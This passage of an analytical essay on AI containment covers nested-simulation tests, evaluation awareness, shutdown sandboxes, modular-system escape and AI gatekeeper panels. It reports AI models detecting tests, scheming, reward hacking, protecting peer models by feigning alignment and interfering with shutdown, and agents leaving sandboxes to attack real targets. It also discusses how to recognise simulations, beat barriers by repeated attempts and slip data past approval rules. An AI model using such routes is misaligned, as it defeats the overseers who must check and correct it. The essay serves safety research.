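Other people have tried to strengthen the AI's doubts. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin argues that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, where someone is testing its benevolence. *The Reverse Basilisk* points out that an AI that knows it has lived in one simulation has much more reason than any human to suspect that it is in another.

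### When doubt spoils the test

Keepers cannot hide the outside world from an AI and also make it wonder whether it has reached that world. Cannell explains that they also learn much less from an AI that suspects a test. If it expects a reward for being good, its good behaviour shows only that it wants the reward. This worries him enough that he would keep religions in which a god judges people after death out of his fantasy worlds. He is somewhat encouraged by Confucianism and Greek philosophy, which suggest that a culture can do without such beliefs.

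*Matrioshka Testing* has this problem in an extreme form, because the keepers announce the test. An AI that behaves well for a million years and through ten levels may be kind or may only be waiting to be released. The keepers would never learn which, so they would have to continue the deception forever.

Doubt about whether its world is real can also make an AI behave worse. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might conclude that nothing it does there can hurt anyone, rather than fear punishment as the scheme requires. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated while it was attacking real ones. For doubt to deter an AI, its keepers therefore have to make it believe in the punishment as well as the simulation.

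### Could an AI recognise the real world?

In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have heard senior people at AI companies propose nested simulations more often than they would like. They expect a superintelligence to recognise the real world easily, and they give three kinds of evidence it could use.

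The first is size. The real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, while simulated environments usually contain much less than it needs. The real world is also big enough to contain everything that produced the AI, including the chips, the data centres and the evolved species that built them. An AI living in the video game Minecraft would find nothing there that could have produced an AI.

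The second is how the world responds to the AI's actions. If a superintelligence makes an extremely clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades may follow over the next day, each partly a response to the ones before. The keepers would find it very hard to work out which trades would really have followed, though they could easily make up a billion of them. The third is that the laws of physics are simple and apply everywhere, whereas a game is full of arbitrary rules.

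The argument from size is the strongest, because it follows partly from what a simulation is. A computer that simulates a world in full must store the state of everything in it, so the simulated world must be smaller than the world that runs it. The shrinkage compounds if each level runs inside the one above. If a tenth of each level's capacity goes to the next, the tenth level down has one ten-billionth of the real world's capacity. Keepers can avoid the repeated shrinkage by running the levels one after another on the same real computers, as *Matrioshka Testing* suggests, but every level will still be smaller than reality.

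The keepers can also simulate in detail only what the AI looks at, and run the world slowly, which nobody inside would notice. These tricks may be enough for an AI that isn't looking for flaws. But a suspicious AI could use one of its world's computers to run a calculation that is hard to do and easy to check, such as finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. If that computer is supposed to be a million times faster than the keepers' own, a calculation that should take it an hour would take them more than a century. Bradbury noticed in 1999 that the arguments against him seemed to assume an AI that had grown large compared with its box.

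The keepers could try to interfere with the AI's mind instead. When it checked how much computing power its world contained, they could give it a false memory of a successful check. It would then be unable to trust its own checks even in the real world. Soares thought that an AI could defend itself against this. It could factor a large number and use the prime factors in many of its other thoughts and actions, which would visibly go wrong if the factors were wrong. The keepers would then have to fake all of those results too, and keep doing so as the AI became more capable. The AI would also be trying to stop them, because the plan depends on it knowing that they interfere.

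Soares accepted that this kind of deception was possible in principle, but concluded that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to fake every check could use that understanding to build an AI that did not need to be deceived. This argument is convincing for a superintelligence but less so for a weaker AI, since changing one belief in a mind may be much easier than giving it good values.

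Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might still wonder whether the whole universe is a simulation. They reply that it would have no reason to think the simulators cared how it treated people, and that other imaginary simulators might want the opposite. This reply works well for unknown simulators but less well against Nelson's promise, because Alice has said what she wants and what her AI will do.

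### How well do current models recognise tests?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript had come from, choosing the questions separately for each model to bring out as much of its ability as they could.

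Their main measure is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. OpenAI's models, for example, went from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83.

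Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts, with scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues also found that the scores depended on which model had written the real transcripts. All the models they compared rated Claude's transcripts as most like real use.

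Some models consider whether they are being tested without being asked, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not. In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are minimums for how often the models noticed a test, since a model can notice one without writing about it. METR, another evaluator, found that GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach depending on the kind of test it thought it was taking.

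A rough calculation shows how such abilities would change the odds in a nested simulation. If a model's scores for test transcripts and real ones follow two bell curves of equal width, then 0.89 means that a typical real transcript gets a score about 4.5 times as likely in real use as in a test. With ten simulated levels, one such clue would change the odds of being in the real world from 1 to 10 to about 1 to 2. Five independent clues would together shift the odds more than the single observation that is 1,000 times more likely in reality. A deployed model handles far more than five conversations, though many of the clues in them would overlap.

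So current models are far from certain whether any one conversation is a test, but they can already detect tests well enough that ten levels would be inadequate if the simulations were no more realistic than ordinary tests. More realistic simulations would help, and so might a crude version of interfering with the AI's mind. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found the internal signals that go with awareness of a test, strengthened or removed them, and changed how safely the model behaved. They did this without understanding the whole mind, which Soares's argument might suggest is necessary. But nobody has shown that it would work on a model that was trying to prevent it.

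### A sandbox the AI is supposed to leave

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer also proposes nested containers, but his plan doesn't require anyone to deceive the AI. He would place it in two sandboxes, one inside the other, give it the main goal of shutting itself down, and tell it where to find the off switch. Other researchers, including the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, had already written about AIs with the goal of shutting down.

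The off switch is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. Conitzer would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI can break out of the inner one as soon as its abilities become worrying. An AI that can reach the switch turns itself off. One that can't does the next best thing, which is to help people through a restricted channel.

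For every dangerous ability, the inner sandbox needs an exit that an AI with that ability could easily open. If the makers worry that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits. An AI that could manipulate people could presumably get one of them to visit the site. The makers could also include puzzles about what other people are thinking and open the sandbox if the AI solves them, but the puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person.

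Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability, and calls some lists dangerous. His informal theorem says that nobody will ever create an AI with a dangerous list, provided that for every such list there is another, lower on every score, for which four things are true:

1. Any AI that scores at least as high as the lower list can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will test an AI that falls between the two lists before they try anything more powerful.
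3. That AI will break out and press the switch immediately.
4. People will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

For example, suppose an AI is dangerous if it scores 8 for both hacking and persuasion, and that scores of 5 are enough to leave the inner sandbox. A lab that tests an AI with scores of 6 will see it shut itself down, and if the lab stops there, it never builds one with scores of 8. The proof is very short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Conitzer says he wrote the assumptions down to show how hard it would be to make the plan foolproof.

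The first assumption requires the makers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The second fails if a lab jumps straight from scores of 4 to scores of 8. The third requires the AI to pursue exactly the goal it was given, in the way its makers intended. An AI that only wants to stop existing might blow up the world to make sure of it, and one that only wants to press the switch might find a way to do so without shutting down. Conitzer would therefore give the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the switch. A language model told earlier to complete every task might also delay the shutdown until it had finished its other work.

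Conitzer also considers an AI that wonders whether the sandboxes are part of a simulation, and he doesn't know what it would do. Another AI might help similar AIs to shut down before pressing its own switch, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it. If an AI took years to find its way out, people might depend on it by the time it turned itself off. He suggests exits that an AI will either find at once or never find.

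The plan can work alongside other safeguards, and it might help even if the makers miss some dangerous abilities, because the AI may first develop one they anticipated. The fourth assumption looks the least realistic. A lab whose best model keeps turning itself off has an expensive product it can't use, and it can fix this by making the inner sandbox slightly stronger. Conitzer warns that if labs do this repeatedly, the AI may eventually be able to break out of the outer sandbox or get people to help it before it can reach the switch.

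## What changes when the boxed system is made of modules?

Conitzer's AI wants to reach its off switch, the AI in Yudkowsky's games wants to leave its box, and an AI in a nested simulation may want to reach the real world. Each of these AIs is a single mind. In a modular system, most of the modules may be too simple to want anything, and a planner may assign the escape as just another subtask to a module that has no information about what the subtask is for.

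### Who does what

In an AI-box experiment, one person does everything on the AI's side, from wanting to be let out to typing the messages.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a modular drug-discovery system in a box and gives it a written goal: find a compound that blocks a certain protein, as soon as possible. A planning module turns the goal into tasks. Subordinate modules run simulations, search databases and move files, and a correspondence module writes to the staff when the system needs something.

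Suppose the planner calculates that the search would finish months earlier if a copy of the whole system ran on larger computers elsewhere. It tells the correspondence module to ask the gatekeeper for approval and the file module to send the necessary files to an outside address. The file module treats this like any other transfer. If the gatekeeper approves, the system has been released. If the files go out without approval, over a connection someone forgot to close, the system has escaped, even though no module intended to defy anyone.

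| Part of the job | AI-box experiment | Modular drug search |
|---|---|---|
| Having the goal | The AI player | A written instruction from the laboratory |
| Planning | The AI player | The planning module |
| Acting | The AI player | The file module |
| Meeting the gatekeeper | The AI player | The correspondence module, or nobody |

A unitary AI might also want to leave only as a means to something else, like the Mario-playing system that wanted a higher score. But the same mind would want the score, break out and talk to any gatekeeper. In the drug search, only the planner connects the transfer with the goal, and the gatekeeper may never deal with the planner.

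### Nobody to question

A gatekeeper in the games could ask the AI why it wanted to leave, look for contradictions in its answers, and form an opinion of its character. Those questions would not help with the drug search. The correspondence module could truthfully answer that it has no wish to leave, and the file module, which cannot talk, has no such wish either. Even the planner may have no goal of its own, since it would plan just as readily for the opposite instruction. The gatekeeper would have to read the plan and the messages that carry it out. That may be easier than reading the thoughts of a single neural network, as long as the modules communicate in a form that people can follow.

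Testing the modules separately would not reveal the problem either. A laboratory that examined the file module alone would find that it moves files correctly, because the danger lies in the instruction it receives from another part of the system. Lampson's rule of transitivity covers programs that a confined program calls. A modular box also needs the reverse precaution of trusting a module at the barrier no more than the least trustworthy module that can send it instructions.

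A narrow module is still much easier to contain than a general one if its outputs are narrow too. For example, if ordinary software discards everything a chess program outputs except legal moves, the program has almost no way to affect anything but the game, however well it plays. Its moves could carry a coded message, like the figures on the bill in Lampson's example, but only to someone looking for one. The file module is far more dangerous, even though it is much less clever, because its job is to send things to other places.

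The drug search also needs a channel out of the box for every database, instrument and software library it uses, and closing these channels would stop the work. An oracle in a locked room has only one channel, which a gatekeeper can watch. If 20 channels each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is flawed. The sandboxes in OpenAI's July incident had a channel that their work required. A gatekeeper trained to resist arguments at the terminal guards only one channel, and possibly the least important.

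### How small chances add up

Yudkowsky stopped playing after two losses, and Tuxedage was upset for days after one. By contrast, a subordinate module takes little compute to run and does not get tired, so a planner can give it the same task again and again. Any task that tests the barrier counts as an escape attempt, even if the planner does not intend it as one.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent. So the chance of at least one success is

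1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

If a barrier stops 999 attempts out of 1,000, the chance that at least one has got through passes one half at the 693rd attempt. Such a barrier will probably not last long in a system that runs thousands of errands a day.

The assumption of independence often fails. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, points out in a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that copies of a model give identical responses to identical inputs. A thousand identical copies in the same circumstances would therefore all succeed or all fail, so the chance of success stays at 0.1 percent.

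Different attempts can also depend on the same condition. For example, the module might be able to get through only if the barrier has a particular flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance of that flaw, and an attempt works one time in ten when it exists, a single attempt still has a 0.1 percent chance of success. But 1,000 attempts together have only about a 1 percent chance, because there is a 99 percent chance that the flaw is absent and they all fail. Correlation made Turchin's layers of defence much weaker than they looked, but here it helps the gatekeeper.

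The opposite happens if the planner learns from failures. If the chance of success starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success passes one half after 37 attempts instead of 693.

Detection changes the result more than any of this. Suppose the staff have some chance of noticing each failed attempt, and that when they notice one, they shut the whole system down for good. With *p* as the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* as the chance that the staff notice a failure, the chance that the system ever gets out cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), however many attempts it makes. With *p* at 0.1 percent and a limit of 1,000 attempts, the chances are:

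| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Chance that the system gets out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Making the barrier ten times stronger without adding detection would reduce the chance of escape from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Noticing one failed attempt in ten would reduce it to 1 percent. So a laboratory may gain more by watching for failed attempts than by improving a barrier that is already good.

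The outcome depends on what the staff do when they notice a failed errand. If they assume that the file module has a fault and restart it, the planner can send it out again, and the chance goes back to 63 percent. This is an easy mistake to make, because failed errands are common in any large system and usually harmless. OpenAI's staff saw some of their agents' behaviour weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face but didn't realise what it meant.

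### Drexler's case for narrow services

So far the planner has had a reason to send the system out. Drexler doubts that a well-designed modular system would contain such a reason. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists mostly of services that each perform a task of limited scope and duration. Together the services could do whatever a general AI could, and some of them would develop new services. None of this requires a single mind that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

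Drexler accepts the argument from instrumental convergence for goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but most practical tasks don't have such goals. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and neither would a far more intelligent translator. He cites in support another of Bostrom's principles, the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a very small goal, and seeking power would be a waste of effort. Developers who train a system to be efficient can train out such actions and even the planning behind them.

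This means that a boxed translator has nothing to gain by leaving, because it will finish its translation before escape could be of any use. Drexler also separates what a system knows from what it is trying to do. A good translator needs to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but this knowledge does not widen its task. If Drexler is right, a laboratory does not have to keep its AI as ignorant as the inhabitants of Cannell's fantasy worlds.

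Drexler concedes that something like the convergent goals will appear in the system as a whole. Useful software survives because people keep it, competition improves the technology, and successful services attract resources. He compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's automatic growth towards light, and thinks that attributing a will to them would be like attributing one to an economy. The distinction is fair, but a box can fail because of such tendencies even if there is no will behind them. In Feynman's story, people began demanding a telephone line and a laboratory for the AI without it having to ask for anything.

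A harder problem is that limiting a system's task may not limit what it does to complete the task. Drexler himself recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead to a plan to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject, and even those may not be enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had definite tasks with definite answers, but they still left their sandboxes. Drexler could reply that better training would have kept them on task, and perhaps it would have. But then keeping a service in its box depends on the training, and somebody has to check that the training worked.

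### When harmless parts make an agent

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an example of how limited services can add up to something with a larger aim. He imagines a company that wants to automate the long-term planning done by its chief executive, using four systems:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
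- Another produces plans that the first one expects to bring high earnings.
- A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- A fourth divides the plan into tasks for further systems.

None of the four modules is designed to make the company rich, but together they make and carry out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of long-term earnings. This is what Carlsmith means by agentic planning, and he stresses that the company would have built the system to do it. He also thinks that modules could interact in complicated ways and produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler shares this worry and calls for research on how to prevent it.

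If this company kept its automated executive in a box, ordinary business planning could undermine the box. Wider access to the outside world would probably raise earnings, so the predictor would give high scores to plans that included it, and the generator would produce more of them. The third system would reject such a plan only if it predicted that the judges would object. No part of the system is averse to confinement, but the whole system favors plans that loosen it as steadily as a unitary agent with the same goal would.

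Carlsmith notes that a modular design at least lets people take over some of the parts, including oversight. A human could replace the third system and read every plan. He expects pressure to remove that person as the other parts become faster, because a human reader will slow everything down. Drexler, by contrast, argues that people can guide and monitor basic research without delaying it, and that when they apply AI to practical problems, their guidance is part of what makes the product valuable.

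The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave his own essay as an example of a task that does not divide well. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding, writing and AI safety would share that impression. He accepted that advanced AI might have modules, but he doubted that people could specify or even understand what each one does without making the system worse than one that had learned its own internal structure. If people cannot say what the modules do, calling them services offers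 no reassurance, because the lobes of a human brain would also count as services, and together they make up a person.

Some long tasks do divide well. Tomas Pueyo, in his newsletter *Uncharted Territories*, describes a paper in which AI agents completed a task of a million steps without an error. The researchers divided the task into tiny pieces and had several agents, running a cheap and fairly old version of ChatGPT, vote on each one. An agent that gets a step wrong 1 percent of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps. If nine such agents vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 80 million steps. A modular system can therefore be far more reliable than its parts, which weakens Turchin's hope that random noise would ruin any long escape plan. The result doesn't answer Ngo, though, because his essay had no tiny pieces that an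 agent could get right without understanding the whole.

Ngo also worried about the overseer, the system that would combine services to perform new tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too, in which case they disagreed about whether such an overseer could compete. In the drug search, the overseer is the planner, which is the part a laboratory would have the most trouble replacing with something simpler.

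Soares made a similar objection in 2022, in a series of imaginary conversations with other researchers whose views he warned he was probably misrepresenting. He told an "Imaginary Eric" that if AI is divided into services, either none of them captures what matters about intelligence, and they are too weak to be important, or one of them contains so much general intelligence that making it safe is as hard as the original problem. In the second case, building a boxed system from modules would make no difference, because the gatekeeper would still face one dangerous mind, even if the other modules were harmless.

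Drexler replied that the objection confused two of his arguments, one of which is about setting AIs to check one another, and that neither assumes the components' intelligence must be limited. His reply removes the choice between weak services and dangerous ones only if a highly intelligent service can have a small goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, such a service is possible, but Soares doubts that anyone knows how to make one. Elsewhere in the same essay, he argues that nobody can yet reliably aim a very capable system at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, because its aims may drift as its abilities grow. He compares this to humans inventing birth control although evolution shaped them to reproduce, and a small goal might drift in the same way.

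Drexler's side of this argument is stronger for modules about as capable as today's specialised software, because people already run translators and chess programs that show no sign of wanting anything. But nobody has shown that the goal of a planner able to manage a whole research programme will stay small. A modular design reduces the number of components in which a laboratory has to solve that problem, but doesn't eliminate it.

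### What has to come together

The two sides are easier to compare if we consider that an agent needs a goal, some understanding of its situation, and the ability to plan and act. These are hard to separate within one person, but people often supply them for one another. A doctor may supply the understanding and the plan while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills. If the patient is in a coma, the doctor supplies everything except the goal. A navigation app plans a route to whatever destination the driver chooses.

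Wanting to get out of a box requires three of the four: a goal that being outside would serve, awareness that there is an outside and a barrier in the way, and enough planning ability to connect them. The fourth, the ability to act, only determines whether the AI can succeed. An AI that is unaware of the outside is in the position of Cannell's villagers. A system with knowledge but no goal has no more wish to leave than an encyclopedia with an article about AI boxing. A planner without a goal can work out how to leave a box without wanting to, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar might get in.

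The three can be in separate components. In the drug search, the goal is in a written instruction and the description of the laboratory's computers is in a database. Something like a wish to leave exists once the planner has read both. The place to watch is therefore the scaffolding, the software that carries information between the modules. A laboratory could withhold from the planner any description of the machines it runs on, unless a task requires it. Drexler considers it natural to give each system only the information relevant to its task, and to leave out its general circumstances.

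This is harder with models trained on internet data. Carlsmith observes that training an AI on huge collections of text seems a poor way to limit what it understands about its position, and that a sophisticated system may infer strategic facts nobody expected it to find. For example, a planner trained on text about data centres can guess that it is running in one.

In a modular system, the goal is easier to monitor, at least when it is a written instruction that people can read and change. But the planner may also have a goal that nobody wrote down, like a human adviser with a conflict of interest. Planning ability and goals are separable in principle, but training a strong general planner might also give it goals of its own. Its plans would then be the best evidence of those goals, and people might not be able to read the plans. Drexler agrees that messages in human language can still be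 unintelligible to humans. He expects capable AIs to be able to explain such messages, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

Drexler's later proposal deliberately divides the functions. For important tasks, he recommends "open agencies" instead of opaque, unitary agents. AI systems make the plans and carry them out, and people guide them. In the drug search, the planner would offer several plans, and a person would choose one before any errand began. The gatekeeper would then see the plan that involves copying the system elsewhere, which is much more informative than a request to approve a file transfer. This would help less if the plans were too long or technical for the person to understand, or so numerous that approving them became a habit.

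### Many copies of one model

The agents of 2026 fit neither picture well. In 2019 Drexler imagined a wide variety of specialised services, but developers now often build a modular system from copies of one general model, each with a different role. One copy plans, others write code or search for information, and another may review the results. Ngo had expected pressure in this direction because services that need similar mental abilities are more efficient to combine. Drexler has since suggested that one model could act as many different agents, each existing only briefly.

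The copies resemble a unitary agent in that they have the same training, knowledge and tendencies, so a laboratory can learn something about all of them by questioning one. They also resemble modules, because each copy receives only its own instructions and messages. Two copies may therefore behave differently, and a copy can carry out a small task without information about the larger plan. Drexler's argument about limited tasks applies only partly to these copies. A copy that answers one question and stops is much like his translator, whereas one that works for days, keeps notes and directs other copies is closer to Ngo's overseer.

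This changes the repeated-attempts calculation too. Different instructions and some built-in randomness make the copies' attempts more varied than 1,000 repetitions of the same action, but the copies still share the model's blind spots. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds should usually lie between 0.1 and 63 percent, though it could be higher if the copies pass on what they have learned.

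The greatest difference is in the module that runs the errand. The file module in the drug search is harmless on its own, and it could never have objected to sending the system elsewhere. A copy of a general model doing the same job has all the planner's abilities and can improvise if something goes wrong. But it can also recognise what the errand is for and object, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they refused to take part in the July intrusion.

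As with repeated attempts, the chance that at least one copy agrees to an improper task rises with the number of copies asked. If each copy has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, a planner that asks 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of finding one that agrees. A refusal protects the box much better if the copy also alerts the staff, or if the scaffolding cancels the task for every copy as soon as one refuses.

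## Can one part of a system be trusted to decide its release?

Suppose the laboratory running the drug search gets tired of answering the system's requests and adds an approval module. The planner now sends its plans to this module, which becomes the gatekeeper and decides whether anything may leave the box. If the module approves copying the whole system to larger computers elsewhere, the system has released itself rather than escaped, even though no person agreed to it.

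How reckless this is depends on what kind of gatekeeper the module is, and on what it replaces.

| Gatekeeper | Main strength | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Understands the situation and can ask for advice | Gives in to arguments, pressure or gifts |
| A committee | The AI has to persuade several people | Members share the same training, or defer to one another |
| A fixed rule in a simple program | Nobody can argue with it | Something dangerous satisfies the rule |
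| Another AI | Reads more, and faster, than a person can | The prisoner persuades it, or it shares the prisoner's aims or mistakes |

### More than one guard

The AI-box games tested only the first of these. Yudkowsky warned that a game against a committee would take much more time than he had. In one variant that nobody seems to have tried, a single player acts out a whole committee. In another, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no right to, like the night janitor with the phone.

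Anders Sandberg suggested a committee in an exchange with Yudkowsky in July 2002. The AI player would use a computer link, while the committee and an audience sat together in one room. He worried that his own gaming group might make it too easy, since at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

Years later, posting as Arenamontanus in the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, Sandberg passed on a colleague's suggestion that real prisoners are a counterexample to the games. Many presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. A prisoner has to deal with a system that can punish disloyal jailers, check their decisions and make sure its rules work. People who are weak individually can be much stronger as part of such a system.

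Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner must still get him past another guard at the front door, who probably cares much less about that prisoner, and that knowing this makes the first guard less likely to try. The poster also suggested giving control of an AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. Another member, Decivre, observed that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but are not given the keys.

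Keeping the keys from the person who talks to the AI seems the most useful idea in the thread, because under Yudkowsky's rules the person who has to listen also decides whether to release it. But Sandberg pointed out that someone without the keys can still run a program the AI wrote, or follow advice that looks harmless. He proposed sending the AI's answers to someone other than the person asking the questions.

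Prisons are only a partial guide, since prisoners are about as clever as their guards. Sandberg thought nobody could prove any arrangement secure against a superintelligence, so its keepers would never know whether they were being prudent or wasting their effort. He also warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid, and called building smart ones "a black art we do not yet understand".

### A rule that nobody can argue with

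Unlike a human gatekeeper, a simple program does not get tired or have personal troubles, such as a sick child, that the system could exploit. But it checks only what its author thought of. Suppose the approval module passes any file that contains only chemical formulas. A long enough list of formulas can encode any other information, including a copy of the system. If the planner searches for plans that the module will approve, it may find a gap in the rule without intending to deceive anyone.

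Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how badly a fixed rule can go wrong. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit the tests, and to report the problem if they could not do the task honestly. An automatic check accepted only submissions that passed all the tests the agents could see, so it rejected every correct program and accepted the ones that cheated.

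In one of the experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and decided instead. It approved 1 of 172 cheats.

A fixed rule is still useful if it can only refuse. Suppose a program blocks every file above a certain size and sends the rest to a person. If the program's author overlooked something, the person may still catch it. If the program could approve files itself, the same oversight would let a file out of the box without human review.

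### An AI as the judge

Vaid's reviewer was a copy of gpt-5.6-luna, the model that was cheating. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a model can hold other copies to a rule it often breaks itself. But the reviewer had a fairly easy question, and the workers were not pleading with it.

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had one AI agent play a prison guard and another play a prisoner, who pleaded for either an extra hour in the prison yard or help escaping. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and human readers judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. Two of the five models kept losing track of their roles. With the other three, the guard granted yard time in 23 to 65 percent of conversations and agreed to an escape in about 3 to 7 percent.

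The escape figures understate how often the guard gave in when asked, because many prisoners never tried. With Meta's Llama 3, the prisoner made no attempt in 91 percent of conversations and succeeded in 3.4 percent, which is more than a third of the conversations in which it tried.

Newer models are better than these at both persuading and refusing, so the difference between the two requests may matter more than the exact rates. A guard that refuses an escape but readily grants another hour in the yard has the same problem as the gatekeeper in Feynman's story, who faces one reasonable request after another.

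The guard's personality, which the researchers set in its instructions, also strongly affected whether the prisoner succeeded. A laboratory with an AI gatekeeper would therefore have to protect the gatekeeper's instructions as carefully as the controls that release the system.

An AI judge might also side with the boxed AI without any persuasion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. Some models made deliberate errors or pretended to be aligned, and some interfered with a shutdown. The researchers' possible explanations, reported in Fortune (2026), include imitation of the way people protect one another and "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

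Such an aversion may not matter much if a refusal only leaves the AI in its box, but it would matter a great deal in a scheme like *Matrioshka Testing*, where the keepers delete an AI that fails.

### Three judges who must agree

A laboratory that doesn't trust any single judge could appoint three and require all of them to approve a release. Suppose each judge misjudges 10 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three approve a dangerous system is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

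Now suppose that a fifth of each judge's errors have a shared cause, such as a trick that none of them has learned to recognise. In 2 percent of cases, all three are then wrong together. In the other 98 percent, each is wrong independently about 8.16 percent of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 percent. The chance that a dangerous system gets past all three is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205,

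or about once in 49 cases. The judges are individually as good as before, but the panel is 20 times worse.

Requiring agreement also holds back safe systems. With independent errors, all three judges correctly approve a safe system with a probability of 0.9³, or 73 percent, so the panel wrongly blocks it 27 percent of the time. A majority vote blocks far fewer:

| Approval needed | Judges' errors | Dangerous system passes | Safe system held back |
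|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Independent | 0.1% | 27% |
| All three | A fifth shared | 2.1% | 24% |
| Two of three | Independent | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two of three | A fifth shared | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Requiring all three judges to approve a release makes the panel 28 times safer than a majority vote if their errors are independent, but less than twice as safe if a fifth of the errors are shared. In the
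 second case, the panel still rejects about a quarter of the laboratory's safe systems. Staff who know this will be tempted to submit a rejected system again, which also gives dangerous systems a second chance to pass.

Real AI judges appear to share more of their errors than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, he used the formula

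*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time.

In the three-judge example, sharing a fifth of the errors amounts to a correlation of only 0.18. At the correlation Kohli measured, a dangerous system would get past all three judges about once in 24 cases. People often disagree about the items he used, so judges might do better on clearer questions. But whether a new kind of AI is safe to release is unlikely to be a clear question.

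Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels on products for sale and found that their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's best single judge matched or beat his panel.

A laboratory could instead choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps in pairs drawn from 15 models. Two judges with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a correlation of *r* between their errors, both accept a false claim with a probability of

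*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When Gorbett and colleagues read the judges' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing judges from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method of reading the activity, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A judge's lower accuracy can outweigh the benefit of its independence. Accuracy also has a drawback, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

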